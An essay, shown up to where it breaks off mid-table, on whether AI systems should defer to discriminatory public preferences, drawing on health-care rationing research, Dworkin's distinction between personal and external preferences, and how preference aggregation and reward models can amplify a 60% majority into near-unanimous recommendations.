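# When AI systems should follow public preferences and when they should override discriminatory ones

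## Public preferences, scarce treatment and AI systems

Public preferences are the views about what should be done that members of the public express in surveys, choice experiments, votes or organised discussion. Developers can build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that act on these preferences, but some of them are discriminatory. People sometimes want others to get less because of a trait, such as origin or disability, that does not justify the difference. Health economists and medical ethicists faced this problem before AI developers did, because health systems must decide who gets treatment when there is not enough for everyone, and many of these systems consult the public about it.

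### Why health systems set priorities

Priority setting means deciding who gets which treatment when resources are limited. Baker, Mason and colleagues (2021), in *Public values and plurality in health priority setting*, note that the term has largely replaced "rationing", which means broadly the same thing but recalls wartime shortages. Once a health service with a fixed budget has cut whatever waste it can, paying for a new drug means spending less on something else, so some patients gain and others lose. Ministries set priorities when they divide budgets, and doctors do so when they choose whom to admit. In a pandemic, the shortage may be of beds or ventilators (machines that breathe for a patient) rather than money.

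Comparing a hip operation with a cancer drug requires a common unit, usually the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year of life multiplied by a weight for its quality. A year in full health has weight 1, and a year in a state that people think no better than being dead has weight 0. A few states get negative weights. Ten years at quality 0.7 make 7 QALYs, as many as seven years in full health. A treatment that raised quality to 0.9 for those ten years would add 2 QALYs, while one that added three years of life at quality 0.7 would add 2.1.

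In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which recommends what the National Health Service should fund, divides a treatment's extra cost by the extra quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) it provides. In a hypothetical example from POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, an ill patient has three years to live at a quality of life of 0.61, or 1.83 QALYs. A new treatment would give her five years at 0.97, or 4.85 QALYs, a gain of 3.02. If the treatment cost an extra £90,600, the health service would pay £30,000 per QALY. This is within the range of £25,000 to £35,000 that NICE now applies to new medicines. Until April 2026, the range was £20,000 to £30,000.

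Patients describe their health on a standard questionnaire, the EQ-5D-5L, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression, each at five levels. The quality weights for these health states come from the general public, usually through time trade-off interviews. The interviewer describes a state and looks for the number of years in full health that the respondent considers as good as ten years in that state. A respondent who settles on seven gives the state a weight of 0.7. For the latest British weights, Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan (2026), in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, used this method to value 102 states with a representative sample of UK adults.

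*Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the Office of Health Economics, a research body in London, explains that these interviews concern the respondent's own health, which is a different question from who should have priority. Public views on priority also enter policy. Since 2022, NICE has multiplied QALY gains by 1.2 or 1.7 for the more severe illnesses, and it defended the change by citing society's preferences. People seem able to distinguish the two questions. *Public attitudes and values in priority setting* (Peacock, 2015) discusses an Israeli survey in which 54% of respondents chose different priorities for the nation than for their own insurance.

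### How researchers gather public views

The simplest method is the paired comparison, in which a respondent sees two options and picks one. In a choice experiment, researchers also describe each option by several attributes, vary these from pair to pair, and use the respondents' choices to work out how much each attribute counts. Street, Street and Flynn (2021), in *Who Gets the Last Bed?*, asked 306 Australians to imagine that they sat on a hospital ethics committee with one intensive-care bed left and two patients, and that the patient without the bed would probably die. Each respondent judged 14 pairs of patients, who differed in age, occupation, caring responsibilities, earlier health and chance of survival. About two-thirds of the respondents considered survival, age and caring responsibilities, though they weighted them differently, and the rest appeared to choose at random.

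The design of such an experiment limits which preferences respondents can express. Street and colleagues deliberately left out sex, disability, ethnicity and citizenship as discriminatory, so their results could not reveal a preference about any of them. Most designs also force a choice. In a Dutch experiment on intensive care, *The perceived deservingness of COVID-19 healthcare in the Netherlands*, respondents had to name one patient, so they could not say that both had an equal claim.

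In a person trade-off, respondents give a number instead of making a choice. Fang, Su and Wu (2025), in *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation*, presented pairs of health programmes to 500 Chinese adults. In one task, programme A gave 5 people 20 extra years of life each, while programme B gave each of its patients 10 extra years. Respondents stated how many patients B would have to treat for the programmes to be equally good. Anyone who cares only about total health will answer 10, since both programmes then yield 100 years. A respondent who answers 20 prefers large gains for a few people to the same total spread more widely, and one who answers 7 prefers the reverse. About 79% of respondents did not simply maximise the total. They tended to spread gains widely when each patient would gain less than about 4.6 years, and to concentrate them above that point.

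In a citizens' jury, people learn about an issue, discuss it, and reach a verdict that they justify with reasons. *Exploring Consent to Use Real-World Data in Lung Cancer Radiotherapy* describes one that met for two days, and Peacock recommends groups of 20 to 30 people over a few days. Despite the name, the verdicts are not binding, as *Having a real say* points out about juries on pandemic vaccines. Baker and colleagues find strengths and weaknesses in both large surveys and juries. A large survey gives everyone an equal voice, but researchers take ill-informed answers at face value and learn nothing about the reasons behind them. Jurors explain their reasons and change their minds, but a group small enough for real discussion may not represent the population.

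### How many answers become one

Aggregation is any rule that turns many people's preferences into one ranking, score or decision. Majority rule picks the option that more than half of respondents prefer. When the answers are numbers, researchers usually take the mean (the sum divided by the number of people) and sometimes the median (the middle answer when sorted).

Whether valuations are combined using the mean or the median can change the result. In *Social tariffs and democratic choice*, Schneider (2021) examined 735 people's valuations of life with extreme pain but no other health problem. The mean was 0.24 and the median 0.43. A minority gave very low values, which pulled the mean below what 58% of respondents wanted. Suppose a drug removed the pain completely for ten years at an extra cost of £228,000. Without discounting future years, the drug gains 7.6 QALYs at £30,000 each if the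 untreated state is given the mean weight, or 5.7 QALYs at £40,000 each if it is given the median. The drug would therefore fall inside NICE's range using the mean but well outside it using the median.

Schneider also shows with three imaginary people that averages can contradict a majority:

| | Value of state 1 | Value of state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person A | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Person B | 0.94 | 0.83 |
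| Person C | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| Median | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Mean | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Two of the three prefer state 1, yet both the median and the mean favour state 2. The weakness of majority rule is that it ignores how strongly people feel, so a tiny benefit to 51 people can outweigh a grave loss to 49. Devlin, Shah and Buckingham (2017) conclude in *What is the Normative Basis for Selecting the Measure of ‘Average’ Preferences* that survey evidence cannot settle which rule to use, because the choice is an ethical one. A vote would not settle it either, since people would first have to agree on how to count the votes.

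A single figure can also hide how divided people are. When Baker and colleagues studied attitudes to costly drugs that extend the lives of dying patients, respondents split about evenly between two main viewpoints, and roughly 10% held a third. Respondents with the most common viewpoint did not take the limited budget into account.

### Value learning

Value learning means building an AI system that infers its goal from human choices, ratings or statements, instead of having programmers specify it. The data are often of the same kind as in a health survey. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, learned people's values from paired comparisons of train journeys, and kept separate results for different groups because one aggregate can misrepresent a varied society. Developers of language models commonly collect comparisons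 between answers and use them to train a reward model, which scores possible outputs. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, observe that this standard method pools everyone's comparisons and largely leaves open how to reconcile people who disagree. They argue that developers face a problem of social choice once a system's decisions affect more than one person, and they illustrate several ways of combining preferences with real human judgements about who should receive a kidney. Like health economists, the developers have to decide whose answers count, how to combine them, and whether to exclude some answers altogether.

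### The ventilator example

In a hypothetical case, a hospital has one free ventilator and two patients who need it. Both have the same chance of survival and the same expected length and quality of life afterwards. One was born in the country and the other is an immigrant. Of 100 members of the public surveyed, 60 would give the ventilator to the native-born patient and 40 to the immigrant. The hospital uses an AI system to recommend who gets the ventilator, and the system's developers have the survey results.

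The invented numbers are plausible. *The importance of citizenship for deserving COVID-19 treatment* (Helbling, Maxwell and colleagues, 2022) reports a choice experiment with about 17,000 respondents in Germany between April 2020 and March 2021. Each respondent saw two patients and chose which should get intensive care and a ventilator first. Immigrants with a residence permit were 10 percentage points less likely to be chosen than German citizens. Chance of survival had a larger effect, with a gap of 26 points between patients at 20% and at 80%, but citizenship mattered more than both age and occupation. If each patient's status was assigned independently with equal odds, half of the pairs had two patients of the same status and added nothing to the gap. The 10-point gap then implies that respondents chose the citizen about 60% of the time when the other patient was an immigrant. The study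 tested citizenship and the invented case concerns birthplace, so the two are similar but not identical.

### Deference, override and the range between them

Deference means acting on the aggregated preference because it is the aggregated preference. A doctor who chooses on medical grounds to treat the patient more likely to survive, and later learns that the public agrees, has not deferred to the public. In the ventilator case, a system that defers to the majority recommends the native-born patient. It will do so whenever the same choice arises, so native-born patients will get every ventilator even though only 60% of the public favors them.

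A hospital can defer partly to public preferences by correcting them before it counts them, which economists and philosophers call preference laundering. Suppose 15 of the 60 respondents who favoured the native-born patient did so only because they wrongly believed that immigrants do worse on ventilators, and they switch sides on learning the truth. The immigrant then wins by 55 to 45 and gets the ventilator. Rogowski and John (2024) argue in *Preferences as fairness judgments* that this approach is difficult because somebody has to make contested judgements about what to correct, and because it is hard to measure what people would want if they were better informed.

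Public preferences have an even smaller role when they only break ties between options that the main considerations leave level. Some medical guidelines already contain tie-breakers. Street and colleagues cite Australian and New Zealand guidance that puts survival first and allows doctors to consider factors such as caring responsibilities only between patients with equal prospects. The two ventilator patients have equal prospects, so a public preference used as a tie-breaker would decide between them, unless the hospital also required the options to be morally equivalent, meaning that moral reasons do not settle the choice.

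Overriding, at the far end of the range, means acting against an aggregated preference, or refusing to count it, on moral or legal grounds. The basic reason, according to Rogowski and John, is that a popular value judgement need not be ethically justified, and they give the example of unfair discrimination against people with disabilities. Baker and colleagues report that some ethicists go further and hold that public opinion is irrelevant to good decisions. A hospital that overrides the 60 respondents still needs another way to decide which of the two patients gets its one ventilator. A coin toss would give each patient an even chance, though the public may not see equal chances of survival as a special reason to use one. Street and colleagues asked after every choice whether a random draw would have been fairer. They expected more agreement when the two patients had the same chance of survival,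 but found no difference.

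## What makes a preference discriminatory

In the ventilator example, 60 of the 100 respondents would give the machine to the native-born patient. Such a preference is discriminatory if the trait behind it doesn't justify treating the patients differently, and people disagree about which traits do. Birthplace is an easy case because it has no bearing on how much either patient needs the ventilator or would gain from it. Age, disability, drinking and parenthood are harder to judge.

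### Content, motive and effect

People may call a preference discriminatory because of its content, its motive or its effect. They object to its content when it names a trait, as "treat the native-born patient first" does, and to its motive when those who hold it feel hostility or contempt for a group. They object to its effect when it leaves a group with less, whatever its content or motive. The 60 respondents' preference names a trait and leaves immigrants with less, but the survey does not show whether they despise immigrants or merely feel closer to people born in the same country.

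A preference can be based on a trait such as race without involving contempt. In 1970 the University of Washington law school rejected a Jewish applicant named DeFunis, whose grades and test scores would have won him a place if he had been black, Filipino, Chicano or American Indian. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended the school in *The DeFunis Case*, a 1976 essay in The New York Review of Books. The policy took race into account, but its purpose was to train more black lawyers and reduce inequality, and people at the school could support it without thinking less of DeFunis.

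A preference can also come from contempt for people it doesn't mention. Dworkin imagines a town that can afford a swimming pool or a theatre, but not both. Some citizens who never swim want the pool because they consider the theatre immoral. Their preference is for a pool, but it comes from a low opinion of actors and audiences. If the swimmers would have won the vote without them, that opinion doesn't affect the result.

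A policy can disadvantage a group even when it doesn't name the group and isn't motivated by hostility. Suppose a government lets unemployment rise to hold down inflation. Black workers will bear more than their share of the burden because prejudiced employers dismiss them first. Dworkin accepts that his argument against prejudice is not enough to rule out such a policy.

A rule against explicitly using traits such as age is easy to get round. According to Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, many believed during the pandemic that an age limit for ventilators would break UK discrimination law, so doctors used "frailty" instead, which the law did not protect. Savulescu regards frailty as a proxy for the chance of survival, length of survival and quality of life. Old and disabled patients could lose out under it much as they would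 under an open age limit.

### Personal and external preferences

Dworkin's test separates personal preferences, which are about what one gets oneself, from external preferences, which are about what other people should get. A white applicant who favours a segregated law school has a personal preference if he wants it because segregation improves his own chances, and an external preference if he wants it because he despises black people. He may have both.

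The argument for separating them starts from a right to be treated as an equal, with the same concern and respect as anyone else, which differs from a right to an equal share. A parent with one dose of a drug and two sick children, one dying and the other uncomfortable, does not show them equal concern by tossing a coin. A policy can therefore leave some people worse off and still treat them as equals, as long as officials take their losses fully into account. Utilitarianism, in the version Dworkin discusses, recommends whichever policy satisfies the most preferences, weighted by their strength. It seems to treat everyone as an equal, because nobody's wishes count for more than anyone else's.

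Dworkin objects to counting external preferences, which are preferences about what other people get. He imagines citizens who are not ill but hold racist political views, and who want scarce medicine to go to a white man rather than to a black man who needs it more. If officials count these preferences, the black patient's chance of treatment depends partly on what strangers think of him. Kinder external preferences can have a similar effect, which Dworkin describes as double counting. Suppose 50 people want a theatre and 40 want a pool for their own use, while 20 people who do not swim support the pool because they admire athletes. The pool wins by 60 to 50, although more people would have used the theatre.

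Personal preferences are often hard to separate from preferences about how others should be treated. A white student's wish for white classmates is personal because it concerns his own company, but he may have it only because he looks down on black people. Dworkin concludes that where prejudice against a minority is strong, adding up preferences cannot fairly justify putting that minority at a disadvantage. He applies this to economic arguments too. If segregated factories are more efficient only because people are prejudiced, segregating them for efficiency still harms black workers because of what others think of them.

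The test excludes every answer in the ventilator survey. None of the 100 respondents needs the ventilator, so all their preferences are external, and the 40 votes for the immigrant are excluded along with the 60 for the native-born patient. Only the two patients have personal preferences at stake, and both want the ventilator. The test would also exclude most other surveys about who should have priority, including the Australian experiment on the last intensive-care bed. Time trade-off interviews would remain, because respondents say how much they value their own health.

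### The objection from generosity

Dworkin's test excludes generous preferences as well as hostile ones. Michael Winger, a New York lawyer, argued in a letter that the case for welfare programmes or charity must depend on external preferences. Dworkin replied in The New York Review of Books in July 1976. He thought nobody could be a liberal without some external preferences, but he objected to officials treating a view's popularity as a reason to act on it. A welfare programme may be justified because it satisfies more personal preferences than it frustrates, or because it is fair, and either justification holds equally where most people oppose the programme. On this view, the 40 respondents who chose the immigrant may have had good reasons, but the number who made that choice is not a further reason to follow it.

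The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart suggested that leaving out external preferences undercounts the people who hold them and so denies them equal concern. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, agrees that the phrase "double counting" begs the question, since counting an external preference is double counting only if it should not have counted at all. Chang still keeps Dworkin's distinction, because officials add up preferences to give everyone's interests equal weight, and a wish that rests on unequal concern for others conflicts with that purpose.

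The legal scholar Edwin Baker proposed a narrower test, which would exclude only preferences that deny people's equal worth. Officials could then count generosity towards the poor while ignoring racism. But Chang describes a white man who is pleased when black people succeed and even more pleased when white people do. He need not think anyone inferior, so Baker's test would allow his preference, as would the economist John Harsanyi's proposal to exclude malicious preferences. If most of the population were like him and officials counted their wishes, black people would get less. Some of the 60 respondents in the ventilator survey may share his preference.

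Chang concludes that hostile preferences should get no weight at all, because a large enough majority could still prevail if their weight were only reduced. Chang takes up a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a prejudiced majority wants to remove a small minority whose mere presence it dislikes. Suppose each member of the minority would lose 1,000 times as much from removal as each member of the majority would gain. Adding up gains and losses then favours removal once the majority is more than 1,000 times as large as the minority. Halving the weight of the majority's gain only raises that threshold to 2,000.

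Surveys can still be useful to someone who refuses to count them as votes. Albertsen, Hallsson and Nielsen (2025), in *The Moral Justifications of Disability Discrimination in Health Care Allocation*, treat ordinary people's judgements as evidence about what is right, though better arguments can outweigh that evidence. This seems compatible with Dworkin's position, since an official who finds the public's reasons convincing is acting on those reasons rather than on a count of votes. Whether a preference is discriminatory then depends on how good the reasons for it are, which varies by trait.

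### Age

Age can matter because it affects how many years a treatment will add. In one of Savulescu's examples, a 20-year-old who receives a transplant will live for roughly another 60 years, and a 60-year-old for roughly another 20. A hospital that maximises QALYs will save the 20-year-old. The British bioethicist John Harris calls QALYs ageist for this reason. He holds that the value of a life depends on how much the person living it values it, so people who equally want to go on living have equal claims. *The application of the QALY measure in the assessment of the effects* gives the standard reply that QALYs are formally not ageist, because a QALY counts the same whoever gains it. Both sides can be right, since a rule that counts every QALY equally can still favour younger patients in practice.

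Age can also matter for reasons of fairness. Harris himself put forward the "fair innings" argument, which holds that everyone should have an equal chance of reaching a certain age, which he put at about 70. *Fair innings?* quotes him calling life after that "the sort of bonus which may be canceled" to help others reach the threshold. The 20-year-old and the 60-year-old therefore have equal claims, but both come before a 75-year-old. The health economist Alan Williams extended the idea to quality of life, giving more weight to health gains for people who would otherwise fall short of a normal lifespan. According to *One and done?*, Williams included himself among the elderly people who should accept less.

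Harris's charge of ageism against QALYs also applies to his own fair innings argument. A 75-year-old may value her life as much as a 60-year-old does, yet she loses priority because of her age alone. The main defence is that age differs from race or sex, because everyone who is old was once young. A rule that favours the young can therefore treat people equally over their whole lives. This defence is weaker when the rule is new, since people who are already 80 lose priority without having benefited from the rule when they were young.

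Official bodies disagreed during the pandemic about whether to give younger patients priority. *Systemising triage*, a comparison of COVID-19 guidelines, reports that intensive-care doctors in Australia and New Zealand gave priority to patients who had lived through fewer life stages when their clinical priority was similar. The Canadian Medical Association and Pakistan's National Bioethics Committee made similar suggestions. A Belgian advisory committee and Spain's health ministry rejected the idea, and the ministry considered it a violation of equal human dignity.

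The British public appears to favour the young more than either QALYs or fair innings would. In a survey about ventilators that Savulescu reports, people strongly supported saving the younger patient even when both would live equally long afterwards, as with a 35-year-old and a 50-year-old who would each gain 20 years. Neither counting QALYs nor Harris's fair-innings threshold of 70 gives a reason for that choice. Savulescu's own reason is that the younger person has had less life so far and so deserves more. Anyone who rejects that reason has to conclude that the public's preference is discriminatory here, even though the QALY formula is not.

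### Disability

Suppose two patients need the same life-saving operation and would each live for 20 years afterwards, one in full health and the other with a disability that lowers the quality weight to 0.7. Saving the first gains 20 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) and saving the second gains 14, so a hospital that maximises QALYs saves the first. A disability may also shorten life, make a treatment less effective or more expensive, or reduce what the patient can earn. Albertsen and colleagues explain that some ethicists think a shorter life is a better reason for giving a patient lower priority than a lower quality of life is. Many also think a disability matters more when it affects the treatment.

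Some critics of the QALY calculation object that it puts disabled people in "double jeopardy", because a person who already lives with a disability suffers a second time by getting less treatment. Other critics hold the "mere-difference" view that disabled lives are not worse in themselves and that most of the disadvantage comes from how society treats disabled people. Harris thinks disability is bad, but he argues that a disabled person can value life as much as anyone else, and that this is what counts.

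*Bubbles under the Wallpaper*, a defence of QALYs, replies that every method of setting priorities has at least one of four unpalatable consequences, and that this kind of discrimination is one of them. For example, if the hospital gave the disabled patient's years a weight of 1, the two lives would count equally, but a treatment that cured the disability would gain no QALYs and appear worthless.

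Health economists seldom use QALYs to choose between individual patients. They usually compare treatments, using average quality weights that ignore patients' other conditions. Albertsen and colleagues therefore consider the problem largely philosophical in standard cost-effectiveness analysis, but they also cite pandemic rules that singled out disabled people. Guidelines in Alabama called for withholding ventilators from people with severe intellectual disabilities or moderate to severe dementia. Savulescu cites a 2024 study of major American transplant centres that found only 26 children with Down syndrome listed for a heart between 1992 and 2020. Those children did about as well as other recipients, but doctors had selected them, so the result may not hold for all children with the condition.

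To find out whether the ethicists' reasons persuade the public, Albertsen and colleagues ran an experiment in July 2023 with a broadly representative sample of 1,100 UK adults. Respondents read about Adam and Bob, who need cataract surgery equally badly. Bob also has arthritis, and the hospital treats only Adam because treating Bob is less cost-effective. The researchers randomly divided respondents into seven groups. Five groups each read a different further reason: patients with arthritis live shorter lives, they have a lower quality of life, they contribute less to the economy, the surgery works less well for them, or it costs more for them. The other two groups read no further reason, and one of them saw the word "condition" instead of "disability".

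Respondents then rated how wrong the decision was on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.81 in the main group, which was given no further reason. Among the groups given a reason, it ranged from 5.52 for higher treatment costs to 5.74 for lower quality of life. These differences could be due to chance (p = 0.34).

The experiment is good evidence that people reject this decision, but weaker evidence that reasons make no difference to them. Every version of the story mentioned that arthritis reduces life expectancy, quality of life and employability, so even the groups given no further reason had read three of the five reasons. The ratings were also so high that a modest effect would have been hard to detect. And because cataract surgery is cheap, respondents may have seen no need to deny it to anyone.

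In the cataract study, the public would have discriminated less than a hospital that followed the story's cost-effectiveness calculation. This may not hold when lives are at stake. Albertsen and colleagues see no reason to expect people to accept disability discrimination more readily in emergencies, but Savulescu reports that respondents in his group's surveys on intensive care, ventilators and vaccines preferred to save people without disabilities. The results might conflict because the stakes differed, or because Savulescu's respondents had to allocate something scarce themselves while those in the cataract study judged somebody else's decision.

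### Drinking, smoking and other conduct

The usual argument for considering conduct is that people who knowingly damage their health have a weaker claim to care than people who fall ill through bad luck. Support for considering conduct varies widely between surveys. *The Relevance of Personal Characteristics in Allocating Health Care Resources* (Winkelhage and Diederich, 2012) cites a national survey in which 71% of respondents favoured higher charges for heavy drinkers and 68% for smokers. In another national survey, only 3% thought health behaviour important in allocating medical services. The questions differed, and a person can want smokers to pay more without wanting them to wait longer for treatment.

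Winkelhage and Diederich carried out their own study in the German city of Bremen in 2009. They gave 120 people 16 cards, each describing an imaginary patient, and asked them to rank the patients by priority. The patients were 16, 37 or 68 years old and had a healthy or an unhealthy lifestyle, which covered smoking, drinking, diet and exercise. They also differed in the type and severity of their illness, how much treatment would help and what it would cost. From the rankings the researchers calculated how much each characteristic influenced people's decisions:

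| Characteristic | Share of total influence |
|---|---|
| Age | 20.9% |
| Severity of illness | 19.6% |
| Improvement in health | 19.5% |
| Lifestyle | 15.3% |
| Treatment costs | 13.5% |
| Type of illness | 11.2% |

Although age comes first in the table, being 16 rather than 68 raised a patient's average score by only 1.25 points, while having a healthy rather than an unhealthy lifestyle raised it by 1.96. This is probably because many respondents cared a great deal about age but disagreed about whom it should favour, so their answers partly cancelled out. For example, respondents with the least education gave 68-year-olds a positive score (0.80), while those with a university degree gave them a negative one (−1.08).

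Respondents were similarly divided over lifestyle. Those with middle and higher education scored a healthy lifestyle at 1.37 and 1.27 respectively, while the least educated scored it at −0.18, close to indifference. The least educated group had only 28 people, and the researchers recruited participants through newspaper advertisements and public offices rather than by random sampling, so the exact figures mean little for Germany as a whole.

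The division matters because education also influences how people live. Winkelhage and Diederich argue that giving patients with unhealthy lifestyles lower priority could widen existing health inequalities, and that doctors often cannot tell whether behavior, genes or environment caused an illness. A rule about smoking and drinking doesn't mention social class, but less educated people might well lose most from it. They were also the group in Bremen that did not support it. A hospital that used the average of all 120 answers would impose the view of the better educated on them.

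### Dependants and social worth

A patient's survival often matters to other people. The philosopher Mogensen (2019), in *Meaning, medicine, and merit*, asks whether a public health service may give priority to patients who contribute more to society, such as gifted surgeons, high earners or volunteers. He imagines two patients, Arkady and Baruq, who would benefit equally from treatment. Treating Arkady would also help Cathy and Desmond, who are worse off than either patient. The numbers stand for how well off each person ends up:

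| | Arkady | Baruq | Cathy | Desmond | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat Arkady | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Treat Baruq | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Utilitarians should treat Arkady, since that produces more total welfare. Egalitarians might object that he was already better off than Baruq, but treating him leaves society more equal as measured by the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality on which 0 means perfect equality. The coefficient is 0.4 if Arkady gets the treatment and 0.5 if Baruq does.

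Mogensen finds other egalitarian theories no better at explaining what would be wrong with choosing Arkady. According to the political theorist Michael Walzer, health care should go only to those who need it, but that principle gives no way to choose between two patients with equal needs. If a hospital may toss a coin between them, it is already using something other than need. Some philosophers object that giving priority to useful patients treats the others as mere means. Mogensen replies that considering someone's usefulness is not the same as treating people as objects.

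Giving higher priority to people who contribute more to society has much less support among the public than in these theories. In an Australian survey that Mogensen cites, 87% of respondents strongly disagreed with it. On this question, a health service that deferred to the public would discriminate less than one that followed utilitarian theory.

Only 39.2% strongly disagreed with giving priority to parents of young children. One reason for the difference may be that losing a parent seriously and obviously harms a child, although a childless patient loses just as much by dying. Mogensen has another explanation. In a country like Britain, access to health care is a sign of equal citizenship, and many people believe that the talented and hard-working deserve more than others. Giving priority to useful patients would resemble a reward for merit, and would therefore suggest that some citizens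 deserve health care more than others. Few people regard having children as that kind of achievement, so giving priority to parents suggests this less strongly.

Mogensen argues that the policy would be insulting even if the officials behind it felt no contempt and cared only about its benefits. He considers this objection serious but thinks it holds only where health care and merit have these meanings. It would not apply, for example, to a private donor deciding which patients abroad to help. Because giving useful patients priority could do a great deal of good, he sees a case for changing what the practice means, preferably by weakening the belief in merit rather than the link between health care and citizenship.

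## Aggregated preferences as the goal of an AI system

After decades of debate, ethicists still disagree about whether a patient's age, disability, drinking or usefulness to others should be allowed to affect who gets treatment. A developer whose system must recommend which of two patients to treat cannot wait for them to agree. Many AI researchers avoid the question by making the system's goal to satisfy people's preferences, so that the system doesn't need a theory of which preferences are fair.

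### The case for deference

The argument for using aggregated preferences begins with the premise that designers don't know which ethical principles or goals to give an AI system. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues point out in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) that philosophers have debated ethical principles for centuries without producing any that a programmer could write down as correct. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks a mistake in specifying goals could be disastrous, because nobody can list every goal and exception with the right weights, and a capable machine would pursue an incomplete list ruthlessly (Quanta Magazine, *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem*, 2020).

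Russell (2019), in *Provably Beneficial AI*, proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain about them and learn about them from human behaviour. In one of his examples, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person values a staple at 51 cents and a paperclip at 49 cents, but the robot starts without this information. The person goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot can then make 90 of one item or 50 of each. Two staples are worth slightly more than one of each ($1.02 against $1.00), but they would lead the robot to make 90 staples, for a total of $46.92. If the person makes one of each, the robot can infer that the two items are worth about the same and make 50 of each, for a total of $51.00. Russell also argues that a robot that is uncertain about human preferences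 has a reason to let people switch it off.

Another premise is that designers have no right to impose their values on everyone else. *Human-Compatible AI*, an article by Gardels in Noema magazine, reprints a passage from Russell's 2019 book about critics who asked what entitled well-off white male Western scientists to choose the values. Russell answers that he does not want to put any values into the machine. It would learn to predict, separately for each person, which life that person would prefer. This could require billions of models, but Russell thinks it is feasible because Facebook already kept more than two billion individual profiles.

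Preferences are also evidence, because people usually know better than a programmer what is good for them, and combining many judgements can cancel out individual mistakes. Noothigattu and colleagues quote an earlier paper that applies this idea to moral judgements. If 25 people judge a question independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 85% of the time. But this works only if people make different mistakes. If a shared prejudice leaves each of them right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 15% of the time, and asking more people lowers that figure further.

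Russell notes that when preferences conflict, somebody has to make a trade-off, whether that is an AI system, the United Nations, Microsoft or God. Adding up everyone's preferences with equal weight at least favours nobody in advance. Russell also denies that this would force one culture's values on another. A machine that maximised the total would follow Chinese people's preferences in matters that affected only them, and Americans' preferences in matters that affected only Americans.

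The argument is strong when people's preferences concern their own lives, but weaker in the ventilator case. If designers have no right to impose their values on the immigrant patient, it is unclear why 60 strangers should have that right. The designers' ignorance of the right values is also no reason to think the majority knows them.

### Preferences for other people's harm

Russell proposes only partial deference to people's preferences. In his 2019 slides, he acknowledges that some people are nasty, and he proposes giving zero weight to "negative-altruism preferences" such as sadism, pride and envy. In his reply to Gardels, he adds that a person's right to life outweighs someone else's religious belief that requires killing that person.

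These exceptions would not settle the ventilator case. Both patients have a right to life and want the ventilator equally, so their own preferences cancel out when a machine adds up everyone's. The preferences of the 100 respondents then decide the outcome, however weak they are. Suppose 10 of the 60 who chose the native-born patient want immigrants to suffer, and the machine ignores those 10 people's preferences. The native-born patient still wins by 50 to 40, which supports Chang's objection that excluding only malicious preferences leaves milder favouritism in place.

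### Letting a learned vote decide

Noothigattu and colleagues would settle ethical dilemmas by a vote, using a model of how the public would vote if there were time to ask. Their method has four steps:

1. People compare pairs of outcomes, a few dozen each.
2. A program works out from each person's answers how much weight that person gives to each feature, such as the number or age of the victims.
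3. The program averages everyone's weights.
4. When a dilemma arises, the system scores the available options with the average weights and picks the highest.

The system averages people's preferences in advance because a driverless car about to crash has only a split second to decide. The researchers built it from about 18 million comparisons made by 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine, a website about such crashes.

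Voting rules can disagree about which option has won, so a designer would normally have to justify choosing one. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that in their system, the option with the highest average score wins, or at least ties for first, under all the common rules they consider. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) finds that many well-known rules behave this way, depending on how the system learns voters' preferences.

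The rules agree because averaging has already removed most of the disagreement. The average weights describe one imaginary voter whose choices vary at random, rather than a divided public. Suppose each of the 60 respondents gives being native-born a weight of +1 and each of the other 40 gives it −1. The average is +0.2, and any positive average makes the system choose the native-born patient every time.

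Like Russell, Noothigattu and colleagues do not defer fully to public preferences. Their system uses the vote only when the dilemma has no technical solution and the law does not determine the answer. A law against choosing patients by origin would therefore override the 60 votes. If no such law exists, the system does not check whether the public is prejudiced.

### How comparisons become a reward model

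Developers of language models also combine many people's preferences, though they seldom describe it as voting. They start with a model that can already write answers and have it produce two answers to the same prompt. A person, called a labeller, picks the better one. The developers then train a reward model to give answers scores that predict many such choices.

The usual formula for this is the Bradley-Terry model, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain in a survey of the field. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

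P(a labeller prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The probability that a labeller prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. If a share P of many labellers prefers A, and the reward model can give each answer any score, the gap settles at ln(P / (1 − P)), the natural logarithm of the odds.

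The developers then train the language model to write answers with high scores, but subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result gives each answer y a probability proportional to

(starting probability of y) × e^(r(y)/λ)

A large λ keeps the model close to where it started, and a small one lets the scores dominate.

### From 60% to 98%

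Suppose the 100 respondents in the ventilator survey are the labellers, and one answer recommends the native-born patient while the other recommends the immigrant. The labellers favour the native-born patient 60 to 40, so the gap in scores is ln(60/40) = ln(1.5), or about 0.41. If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer and the penalty strength is 0.1, dividing the gap by 0.1 makes it ten times as large. The odds therefore become 1.5 to the power 10, or about 57.7 to 1, and the trained system recommends the native-born patient about 98% of the time.

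The result depends heavily on the penalty:

| Penalty strength λ | Odds for the native-born patient | How often the system recommends that patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
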